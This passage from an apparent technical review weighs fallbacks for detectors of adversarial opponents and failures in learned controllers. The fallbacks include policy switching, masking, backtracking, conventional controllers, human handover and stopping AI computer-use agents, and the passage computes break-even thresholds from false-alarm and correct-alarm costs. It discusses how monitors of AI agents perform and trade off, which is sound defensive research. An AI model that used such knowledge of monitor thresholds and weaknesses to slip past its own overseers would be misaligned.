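A victim with several retrained policies could choose the one that suits its current opponent. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) describes an agent that monitors its errors in predicting an opponent. When the opponent seems to have changed its policy, the agent switches to the response that fits the most probable new policy. A false alarm would do less harm under this approach if the chosen response also worked reasonably well against harmless opponents. However, the prepared responses might all be unsuitable for an entirely new adversary.

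### Fallbacks with other costs

The break-even rule applies to any fallback. If a false alarm costs *c* and a correct alarm gains *g*, the fallback is worth using when

q > c/(c + g)

For a self-driving car that slows down when it detects a possible attack, a correct alarm might prevent a crash and a false one might delay the passengers. If the benefit of a correct alarm (*g*) is 100 times the harm of a false one (*c*), the car should slow down whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%. The defender has to measure *g* and *c* on the same scale, but it doesn't have to be win rate.

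Stopping and starting again can waste a lot of effort. In the robot-arm study, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured losses in resets and counted the time for a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. Stopping a doomed attempt immediately saved time worth about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.3 resets. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would lose more than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than about 3% of successful attempts. The real monitor reacted later, which lowered that limit to 1.0%. It raised false alarms in 7.3% of successful attempts, so the combined loss of time and resets per completed task was higher than if it had never stopped an attempt.

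When the same alarms triggered the recovery routine instead of a reset, the cost they added fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing for the two main robot controllers. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data. For a controller that failed more often, one monitor reduced the cost by stopping attempts early, as expected from the break-even rule.

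A fallback that does less harm after a false alarm can justify a lower threshold. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a robot-arm detector that caught 80% of failures with 2.0% false alarms at one threshold, and 96% with 6.1% at a lower one. Failures made up 135 of the 2,772 test episodes, so the lower threshold would catch about 22 more failures and raise about 108 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a false alarm loses less than a fifth of what a correct alarm gains. Masking in *You Shall Not Pass* would not meet this condition, because it loses more than a third of what it gains, but a brief backtracking movement might.

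Some fallbacks perform well enough to use most of the time. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller for an electricity network hands over to a conventional optimisation method when it is uncertain. With the detector set to miss at most 10% of critical cases, the fallback ran in 75.8% of test episodes and, in critical cases, removed 94.0% of the excess cost from breaking the network's operating limits. Using the fallback that often would not be worthwhile for a masked runner unless adversaries were common.

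Another option is to hand control to a person, as Vyas and colleagues suggest for a car whose detector finds abnormal activations. This avoids the loss of skill that masking causes, but the person needs time to understand the situation. In a game where the runner falls within seconds, a human could hardly take over soon enough. The person may also stop taking alarms seriously if most are false. If 1% of opponents are adversarial, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of normal opponents, about five of every six alarms would be false.

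*CURA* (2026), which tested alarms for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, gives some idea of the trade-off. At a threshold with 10% false alarms, stopping at every alarm cut the agent's text output by 28.3% but lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. Passing flagged tasks on instead of stopping them avoided this loss, but a person or another system then had to finish them.

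The right threshold for alerting a person can therefore differ from the right one for automatic action. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recommends a strict threshold for automatically resetting a software agent, which caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms in the test. For alerting a human operator, it recommends a looser threshold, which caught 85.2% of failures, with 86.4% of alarms correct. However, the paper's results imply that about 84% of the test runs failed, so alarms raised at random would have been correct almost as often. If most opponents were harmless, a much larger share of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be false.
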